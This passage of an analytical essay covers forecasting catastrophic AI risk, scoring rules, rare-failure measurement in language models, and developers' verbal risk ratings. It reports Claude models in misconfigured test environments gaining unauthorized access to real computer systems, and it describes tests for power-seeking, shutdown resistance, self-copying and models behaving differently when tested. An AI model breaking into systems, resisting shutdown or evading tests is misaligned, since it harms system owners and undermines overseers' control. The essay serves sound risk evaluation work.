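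| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present estimate of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The researchers combined the pair's estimates of the chance of a positive finding into a single figure of about 22%. At that probability, the gap after 2030 will average about 21.7 points, so the best crux closes about one point, or roughly 5%, of the present gap. The gap narrows if the testers find nothing, because Yael then becomes less worried, and grows if they do find these abilities.

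Blake and Yael would disagree even about that 5%. Blake's own 15% implies that the gap should shrink by about 1.8 points, because he expects the tests to reassure Yael. Yael's 31.5% implies that it should hardly shrink, because her possible future estimates average out to her present one, as Alice's do, and Blake's barely change either way. Two people can both be consistent and quite open to evidence, yet each expect the other to do most of the revising.

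The most informative question for each group was about the future estimates of people on its own side. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates. If they did, the concerned group's median would fall to 6% and the sceptics' would stay at 0.10%. If they didn't, which is more likely, the concerned group's median would rise to about 32%, so on balance the answer should widen the gap between the groups.

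### Why the gap stayed open

One explanation for the stalemate of 2022 is that participants were attached to their views. Karger and colleagues find the stalemate puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed and had little fear of being embarrassed by events. As evidence, the abstract on the Wharton School page reports that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and that they overestimated how worried others were.

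The extreme long-run forecasts could equally be sincere. Someone who thinks the danger begins when AI surpasses humans had no reason in 2022 to predict a disaster by 2024. It is harder to explain this way why forecasters overestimated other people's worry, but people who mostly talk to those who agree with them often make that mistake. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is widespread, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

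Scholars in other fields who collaborate with their opponents don't readily change their minds either. Isch, Clark and Tetlock (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked 29 scholars from 13 such collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. These scholars had new data from joint experiments to consider, while the AI forecasters mostly had each other's arguments.

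The gap could also persist because the two groups started from different assumptions, even if nobody is stubborn. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people cannot end up with different estimates if they start with identical priors, know each other's estimates and trust each other's rationality. Real people rarely start with identical priors. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species have often fared badly when a more intelligent one arrived, as when many large mammals died out as humans spread across the continents.

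The two groups also multiplied the probabilities of different events. Sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while the concerned group argued that many things would have to go right for it to survive. If extinction requires five independent failures, each with a 1 in 4 chance, the chance of all five is about 0.1%. If survival requires five independent successes, each with a 95% chance, the chance that at least one fails is about 23%. These probabilities are invented and none looks extreme, but the results are close to the two groups' starting medians.

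Bayes' rule does not bring such people together when they agree about the strength of new evidence. Both multiply their odds by the same likelihood ratio, so the ratio between their odds never changes:

| Evidence | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 208 |
| Ten times as probable if catastrophe is coming | 1.2% | 71% | 70 | 208 |
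| Ten times as probable if it is not | 0.012% | 2.4% | 2.4 | 208 |

Alarming evidence makes the two sides' estimates diverge, and reassuring evidence brings both close to zero. Evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 16,000 to raise the sceptic's estimate to 95%. The two sides' failure to converge after eight weeks of discussion is therefore weak evidence that either is irrational, but it means that at least one is badly wrong or started from a poor base rate.

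The discussions may have told people only what they already expected to hear. An argument that a forecaster has already taken into account has a likelihood ratio of 1 when heard again, so it should not change the estimate. When the project ended, both groups could list most of the other's main arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned view left out the first claim on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. If the sceptics had never really considered this claim, it could still have changed their estimates.

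Nobody asked participants beforehand how persuasive they expected the other side to be, so it is unclear whether they revised little because they were attached to their views or because the arguments were no longer new to them. The difference in starting points has the most direct support, because participants described it themselves and it also appears in their other forecasts. When the question changed from existential catastrophe to AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%. The ratio between their odds fell from about 200 to under 50. Some sceptics evidently had stronger doubts that AI would kill the last survivors than that it could kill billions.

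The two groups nearly agreed on the chance that AI would cause at least one very bad outcome in the next thousand years. The sceptics put it at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population through misaligned AI and a collapse in human well-being, so part of the agreement comes from counting less extreme harms. The rest comes from the longer period, because the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

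### An audience at Harvard

People who haven't heard the arguments before revise their estimates more readily. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event.

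Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. They picked one of seven ranges for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, on the assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people, 61%, chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Kestin and Soares found that familiarity with the subject made a large difference:

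| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing about the subject.) The four groups had started with similar estimates, so having more room to rise does not explain why the newcomers moved further. This pattern would appear if arguments lose their force once people have heard them, and it fits the lack of movement among the forecasters. It would also appear if newcomers were more easily swayed by a confident speaker. The expert row is weak evidence because only two people in it changed their estimates.

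Anyone who goes to hear someone who co-wrote a book with that title can guess which way he will argue. If they expect the talk to leave them more worried, they should already have raised their estimate, as Alice should. Of the 35 people who changed their estimates, 29 raised them, but this does not by itself show that they made that error, because they all heard the same talk. If it was better than they expected, most of them should have raised their estimates, just as most should have lowered them after a worse one. It would take many talks, some of them disappointing, to show that audiences move upward too predictably. The audience was also self-selected, and people who answer the same questions straight after a persuasive talk may feel some pressure to say it persuaded them.

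### How forecasts of AI progress fared

Forecasts of how fast AI improves are separate from forecasts of catastrophe, and many of them already have answers. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament did. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results in AI:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
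|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The median superforecaster had expected AI to win an Olympiad gold in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. The actual result was 3.7 times as probable under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters', a likelihood ratio of 3.7 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65. That would be strong evidence if the results were independent, but they all stem from rapid improvement in language models, so the true figure is probably much closer to 4.

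Across all settled questions, the superforecasters and the experts in each field were about equally accurate. The experts did better on AI but worse on some climate technology. Machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 320,000 tonnes and the median expert 600,000. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat a rule that predicted no change.

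Forecasters' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk, so a good record on near-term questions doesn't yet show whose estimate of catastrophe to trust. The accurate forecasters may have been good at predicting test scores and the price of hydrogen, which is a different skill from judging whether an AI system smarter than people would turn against them.

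Later forecasts of AI progress also turned out too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public missed by the most, AI experts were closer but still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he forecast a top score of 32% on a hard mathematics test by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

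Two forecasting groups then brought their dates forward. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reported that all its authors now thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest date had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. The other group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026).

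### What a run of revisions can prove

Alice's calculation applies to any forecast. A rational forecaster can expect to revise their estimate, even by a lot, but the possible rises and falls must balance on average. If someone can predict which way their estimate will move on average, they have evidence they haven't used. A long series of revisions in one direction is therefore a reason to suspect that the forecaster isn't using all their evidence.

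The direction of a run of revisions affects how suspicious it is. For someone who follows Bayes' rule perfectly, the chance of a rise times its average size must equal the chance of a fall times its average size, so frequent small falls can balance rare large rises. The resident near the chemical plant has about a 99% chance of seeing ten quiet years in a row and lowering the estimate slightly after each one, so ten small downward revisions in a row would not be a sign of bias.

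Large upward revisions are harder to excuse. A forecaster's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, so someone at 1% should see at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10%. Rosenberg and colleagues make the same point about the sceptics, who at 0.1% could not consistently see more than a 10% chance of rising above 1%. A sceptic at 0.12% should likewise see at most about a 1 in 170 chance of ever reaching the concerned group's 20%. If many such sceptics reached 20% on unrelated questions, their original estimates would almost certainly have been too low, but if they all did so on the single question of AI, they could have shared one rare surprise.

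Forecasters' median dates for an invention tend to move later while it hasn't arrived. Suppose a forecaster thinks an invention has the same chance of arriving in any year, and a 50% chance of arriving within ten years. There is a 93% chance that it won't arrive in the first year, in which case the forecaster must make the median date a year later. The occasional early arrival balances out these delays. Because postponements are expected, revisions toward earlier dates are more informative than the same number of postponements.

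The November 2026 revisions were a single step by each of two groups responding to much the same developments, so they don't show that either group had been reasoning badly. Todd's findings are more troubling for forecasters in general, because people made some of the forecasts he scored when results that beat the 2022 forecasts were already public. They could have raised their forecasts after seeing AI exceed expectations once, but on average they seem not to have raised them enough. The next forecasts won't necessarily be too low, though, since forecasters may now overcorrect.

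None of this shows how far estimates of catastrophe should rise. In 2023 both groups already expected that by 2100 there would be powerful AI, defined as better than people at more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. If a sceptic at 0.12% became certain that such AI was coming, and changed no other belief, their estimate of catastrophe would rise only to about 0.13%. The sceptics had also given a median estimate of catastrophe of 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematics problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it didn't. So a sceptic who keeps the same estimate after seeing AI do brilliantly at mathematics may be acting as they predicted.

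Earlier arrival could matter more in other ways, because it would leave less time to make AI safe and more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. It might also cast doubt on the sceptics' expectation that AI would not displace humans as the main force in the world until about 2450. A sceptic who moved that date into this century would lose one of the main reasons for a low estimate, and could no longer justify staying at 0.12% just because the original forecast had allowed for powerful AI.

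## How estimates of rare AI failures can be checked and reported

People improve at forecasting by finding out how wrong they were, but they seldom find out when the probabilities are tiny. Even when outcomes are known quickly, errors in tiny probabilities hardly affect the usual scores. Tournaments grade forecasts with a scoring rule, a formula that compares a probability with the outcome. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

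Suppose the true chance of a failure is 0.01% and a forecaster says 1%, which overstates the expected loss a hundredfold. Over many such forecasts, this error adds an average of only (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001, to the Brier score. Saying 50% when the true chance is 60% adds 0.01, a hundred times as much.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the error costs an average of

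p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

| True chance | Forecast | Average cost, Brier | Average cost, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0095 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.036 |

The logarithmic score penalizes the hundredfold overstatement about half as much as the ten-point error near the middle of the scale. It penalizes understating the risk nearly four times as much as overstating it, while the Brier score penalizes both errors equally. But the logarithmic score's advantage shrinks at smaller probabilities, where calling a 1 in a million chance 1 in 10,000 adds only about 0.0001 to the score.

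These penalties are also long-run averages. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 0.01% will score better than one who says 1% whenever it doesn't happen, which is 99 times out of 100.

### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

Testers can run an AI system many times and count failures. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, they need a run of n independent trials without a failure, so long that a system with that rate would get through it only 5% of the time:

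0.9999^n = 0.05, so n is about 30,000

As a rule of thumb, the number of trials without a failure needed to rule out a failure rate above a given level, with 95% confidence, is 3 divided by that rate. That means about 300 trials for a rate of 1 in 100, 30,000 for 1 in 10,000, and 3 million for 1 in a million. If one failure occurs, the 30,000 rises to about 47,000. This method is impractical when each trial is a year of human history, because it would take too long.

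The trials must also differ from one another, since 30,000 near-copies of one request amount to little more than one trial. And someone has to notice the failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which a misconfigured test environment let Claude models onto the internet, where they gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's August risk report, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and Anthropic learned of the break-ins only from a later review.

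Three failures in 141,006 trials is a rate of about 1 in 47,000. At that rate, a run of 30,000 trials has a 53% chance of showing no failures. The models were deliberately running without their usual safeguards against hacking, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. Before the review, the record would have appeared to show 141,006 trials without a break-in.

### What forecasters lose by rounding

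If people can't check tiny probabilities, they may wonder whether exact numbers are worth giving. The best evidence that precision is useful comes from *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), which analysed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters in tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015.

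Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0% to 100% into ranges, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range and recalculated the Brier scores. Two ranges correspond roughly to whether or not an analyst says "we judge that", and three to low, medium and high confidence. The last row uses seven unequal ranges that US intelligence agencies attach to phrases such as "very unlikely".

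| Rounded to | Average worsening, all forecasters | Average worsening, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ranges | 31% | 562% |
| 3 ranges | 12% | 236% |
| 7 equal ranges | 1.9% | 40% |
| 7 official ranges | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their original scores were so low. A forecaster who gives 1% to something that doesn't happen scores 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to 7%, the middle of the lowest of seven equal ranges, raises the score to 0.0049, which is 49 times worse but still excellent.

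Among forecasters as a whole, rounding improved the median logarithmic score by 7.5% in the lowest and highest ranges, which suggests that many of them were overconfident.

We can learn little from these results about probabilities far below 1%. The lowest of the seven equal ranges ran from 0% to 14%, and the researchers replaced every 0% forecast with 1% when calculating the logarithmic score. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 ranges, each about nine percentage points wide. The forecasts had an average horizon of 76 days. The study is a good reason to write "5%" instead of "unlikely", but it can't show that anyone can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

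### Taleb and Tetlock on extreme losses

In 2022 Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, and two colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade" because they thought skill at yes-or-no questions was passing for knowledge of disasters. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who helped lead the Good Judgment Project, replied with Lu and Mellers in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the project had never aimed to estimate extreme risks. They explained that its sponsors chose questions about events that experts thought were 10% to 90% likely, so that forecasters could learn from quick results.

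Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered that the probability of passing some threshold of harm reveals very little about the harm to expect. If K is the threshold, the expected loss from events beyond it is

K × P(loss > K) + ∫ P(loss > x) dx, with x running from K upwards

The first term is the probability times the harm at the threshold. The second accounts for how far losses might exceed the threshold, and it can be much larger than the first.

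Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance that a war will kill more than a million people. Beyond that point, let the probability fall as a power of the death toll, so that the chance of more than x deaths is 1% × (1 million/x)^α. The smaller α is, the more likely the very worst wars are. With deaths capped at 8 billion, the expected losses are as follows:

| α | Expected deaths from wars that kill over a million |
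|---|---|
| 3 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 million |

The forecaster is right about the 1% in every row but could still misjudge the expected loss by a factor of more than a hundred. Taleb and colleagues estimate that α is well below 1 for both pandemics and wars, which would make the expected loss infinite if there were no limit on deaths.

Tetlock and colleagues conceded that their methods may lose all their power as events become rarer, though neither side knows how rare events must be for that to happen. They also argued that anyone can invent a worst case for a new crop or a particle collider, and that without some judgement of probability, every such story would be enough to block the project. Taleb's reply doesn't really answer this. He would reserve extreme caution for risks that can multiply, as epidemics do, but people still have to decide which stories describe such risks.

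The two sides also disagree about whether better probabilities are useful. Taleb and colleagues doubt that revising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any decision. Tetlock and colleagues ask what an American president would have done in late 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. Both could be right, since a tenfold increase in expected loss justifies spending that a two-percentage-point increase in probability does not.

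Taleb's mathematical objection is much weaker for human extinction, because the size of the loss is fixed. For a catastrophe defined as killing at least a tenth of humanity, the death toll can be at most ten times the threshold. The harder problem for forecasts of AI catastrophe is that nobody has shown skill at estimating events this rare, as Tetlock's side conceded.

### Measuring rare failures in language models

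Developers can measure the probability of some AI failures instead of relying on judgement. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999,999 times in a million still has some probability of answering it, and testers can estimate that probability without waiting for the model to answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such estimates from a small test to forecast the worst cases in a much larger deployment. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested the company's own models.

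Researchers first measured each request's failure probability, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer. They then converted each of the ten highest probabilities, p, into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that Taleb recommends for disasters, implies that under fairly general conditions these top scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. Extending the line gives an estimate of the failure probability for the worst request in 10,000 or 100,000.

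In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the logarithm of the worst probability by the same fraction. Suppose that the worst request in 100 has a failure probability of 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast keeps shrinking it by a third:

| Number of requests | Failure probability of the worst one | |
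|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

An ordinary test that asked for one answer to each of the 1,000 requests would very probably have found nothing wrong.

The risk of failure can also add up over many requests, even when no single one is especially dangerous. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

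Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. On a logarithmic scale, the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, so a minority of very large errors must account for much of the average. A forecast that is too low makes a system look safer than it is. This happened with 34% of the forecasts, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

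They also tested models for power-seeking, resistance to being shut down, and attempts to copy themselves elsewhere. They varied the standing instructions that tell a model what job it is doing, and asked it multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the small test had made the model more likely than not to choose the bad option. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what it does when it has real work and tools.

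The researchers forecast at most 1,000 times beyond the size of their test, because they needed to check their forecasts. They suggest the line could be extended to billions of requests, but nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far. The method also assumes that requests in deployment resemble those in the test. People who want to misuse a model change their approach when it fails, and a model that detects a test may behave differently in deployment.

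These methods suit failures that recur. A company can sample thousands of harmful answers, measure how close the model came to giving one, and compare its forecast with the results of a larger test. An unprecedented catastrophe has no past cases from which to draw the ten worst. It might require a future model, a security lapse and a slow response by governments. Measuring how often a model tries to evade shutdown could inform the estimate of one step in that chain, but the rest would still depend on judgement.

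### From "very low" to "low"

Developers mostly report that judgement in words. Anthropic's pilot report, published in October 2025, found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of its models acting on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6 and, in April 2026, "very low, but higher than for previous models" for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave no probability or time period with these ratings, so readers can't tell how much the risk had risen.

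Misreading words that describe probability can have serious consequences. Friedman and colleagues write that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put its chance of success at about 30% but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". He took this to mean the odds were good.

Adjacent verbal risk ratings are easy to mix up. On 25 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its report on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had "low" for the alignment risk where the main text had "very low". Seven weeks later the company raised its actual rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

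In the passages thezvi quotes from the August report, Anthropic bases its rating on an expected loss. This is the product of the probability that a model is misaligned in a given way, the harm if it is, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would miss. The formula is sound, but the report describes the inputs in words instead of numbers. It calls one kind of hidden misalignment "very unlikely" and its harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If the first phrase means between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20, and the second leaves between 20% and 45% of the harm, the product of the two varies more than a hundredfold.

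The argument as a whole led to a rating of "very low", which Anthropic then raised to "low" because it had become less certain. Ord and colleagues' argument from faulty analysis supports raising the rating, but readers can't tell from the two labels how much the estimate changed. Any estimate that assumes working filters also needs to allow for lapses. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap that the same report disclosed.

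Much of Anthropic's argument depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. Anthropic says that evidence against this claim would do the most damage to its conclusion, and that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. What rating would follow is much less clear.

Outside reviewers can test an argument of this kind even when it contains no numbers. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low, and concluded that the report didn't adequately support it. METR was judging the argument, so it could reach this conclusion without thinking the risk was high. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the published text afterwards. According to thezvi, the trust that oversees Anthropic could have requested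 an outside review of the August report but had not.

Official bodies do not yet agree on how to define the risks they rate. The International AI Safety Report and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI differ on which outcomes count as loss of control and on the expected timing of those outcomes.

### The case for numerical thresholds

A numerical estimate of risk can be compared with a limit. If a regulator will accept at most 100 expected deaths a year from a system whose failure could kill a million people, the chance of failure must be no higher than 1 in 10,000 a year. A developer who puts the chance at 1 in 50,000 has made a specific claim that others can challenge. Numerical estimates can also be combined. If each of ten models has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is about 1%, even though each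 model's risk might be described as "very low" on its own.

Other fields already ask assessors to quantify their uncertainty. The European Food Safety Authority, for example, tells its assessors to do so where they can, unless the law or the officials they advise require an unqualified conclusion. They can often draw on data about exposure and toxicity, so this is easier for them than for people assessing AI.

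A developer that must show a risk below 1 in 10,000 may skew its analysis to reach 1 in 20,000, and nobody could refute that figure from experience, for the reasons given above. A threshold is therefore more useful when the developer must also publish the steps behind its estimate, which METR would need in order to dispute it, and when the limit applies to something testers can measure, such as how often a model attempts a break-in.

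### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a CSET paper, Lohn (2026) proposes that experts report their ignorance separately. An expert divides 100% into three parts: the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, the strength of the evidence against it, and ignorance. Lohn calls the first part belief. Plausibility is belief plus ignorance.

The same probability can reflect very different states of knowledge. Lohn calculates probability as the evidence for an event divided by the total evidence for and against it. An expert who says 25% might assign 25% to evidence for, 75% to evidence against and nothing to ignorance. Belief (the evidence for) and plausibility (the evidence for plus ignorance) are then both 25%. Another expert who says 25% might assign 0.1% to evidence for, 0.3% to evidence against and 99.6% to ignorance, which gives a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility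 of 99.7%. Lohn shows that the sceptical and concerned forecasters of 2023 could have had the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and differed only in how much evidence they saw against it. Nobody asked the forecasters for this breakdown, so this is only a possibility.

Reporting ignorance separately would also show how firm an estimate is. The expert with 99.6% ignorance should expect to move a long way.

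The method can give very different results when it combines experts' estimates. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's answer represents ignorance, their combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility, while another gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming.

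A wide range may also give an official no basis for a decision. Almost any danger that nobody has studied has a plausibility near 100%, including the invented ones that worried Tetlock. To decide how much to spend, the official still needs to settle on a figure between the two ends of the range. Lohn's practical proposal, which is more modest than the mathematics, is that officials keep asking for a probability and also ask how strong the evidence is for the danger and how strong it is against.

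### Deciding in advance what would change the estimate

Whichever format experts use, they can write down beforehand what they would conclude from each possible result. The cruxes in the adversarial collaboration of 2023 had this form. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, and is about to search its records for unauthorized break-ins. The developer puts the chance of finding one at 40% if the tendency exists and 2% if it doesn't. Finding one has a likelihood ratio of 20, so it should raise the estimate to about 1 in 51. Finding none should lower it to about 1 in 1,600.

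If the developer publishes these figures before the search, people will find it much harder to conclude afterwards that a break-in was to be expected all along. A written estimate can also be checked if people later misremember it, as they seem to have done with their estimates of terrorism risk after 2001.

AI companies have tried a version of this without the probabilities. In its October 2025 report, Anthropic described a commitment to make a full case for safety once a model passed a capability threshold. The policy is voluntary. Anthropic (2026) rewrote it in February, and by July the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. The blogger thezvi finds that the newer thresholds are more detailed and that the one for biological weapons is narrower. He now expects any leading company to adjust a threshold when a model that seems harmless crosses it. Companies need some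 freedom to correct a bad rule, as thezvi accepts, but a rule they can change whenever it becomes inconvenient does not bind them.

Measured failure rates would be better triggers for action than broad descriptions of capability. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest failure probability seen so far in deployment and forecasting how much longer the model can run at low risk. A company could promise to withdraw a model when that forecast passes a stated number, and an outsider with access to the data could check whether the forecast had passed it.

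Commitments of this kind can't cover evidence that nobody thought to list. Anthropic's August report sets out eight ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe and argues that each is unlikely or would run into safeguards. But thezvi objects that preparing for eight named dangers teaches people little about how they would cope with a ninth. A developer can still commit to a procedure for surprises, such as having outsiders set the new estimate within a fixed number of days. Companies might also stop looking for evidence that would oblige them to act, so they have to commit to searching for it as well as responding to it.
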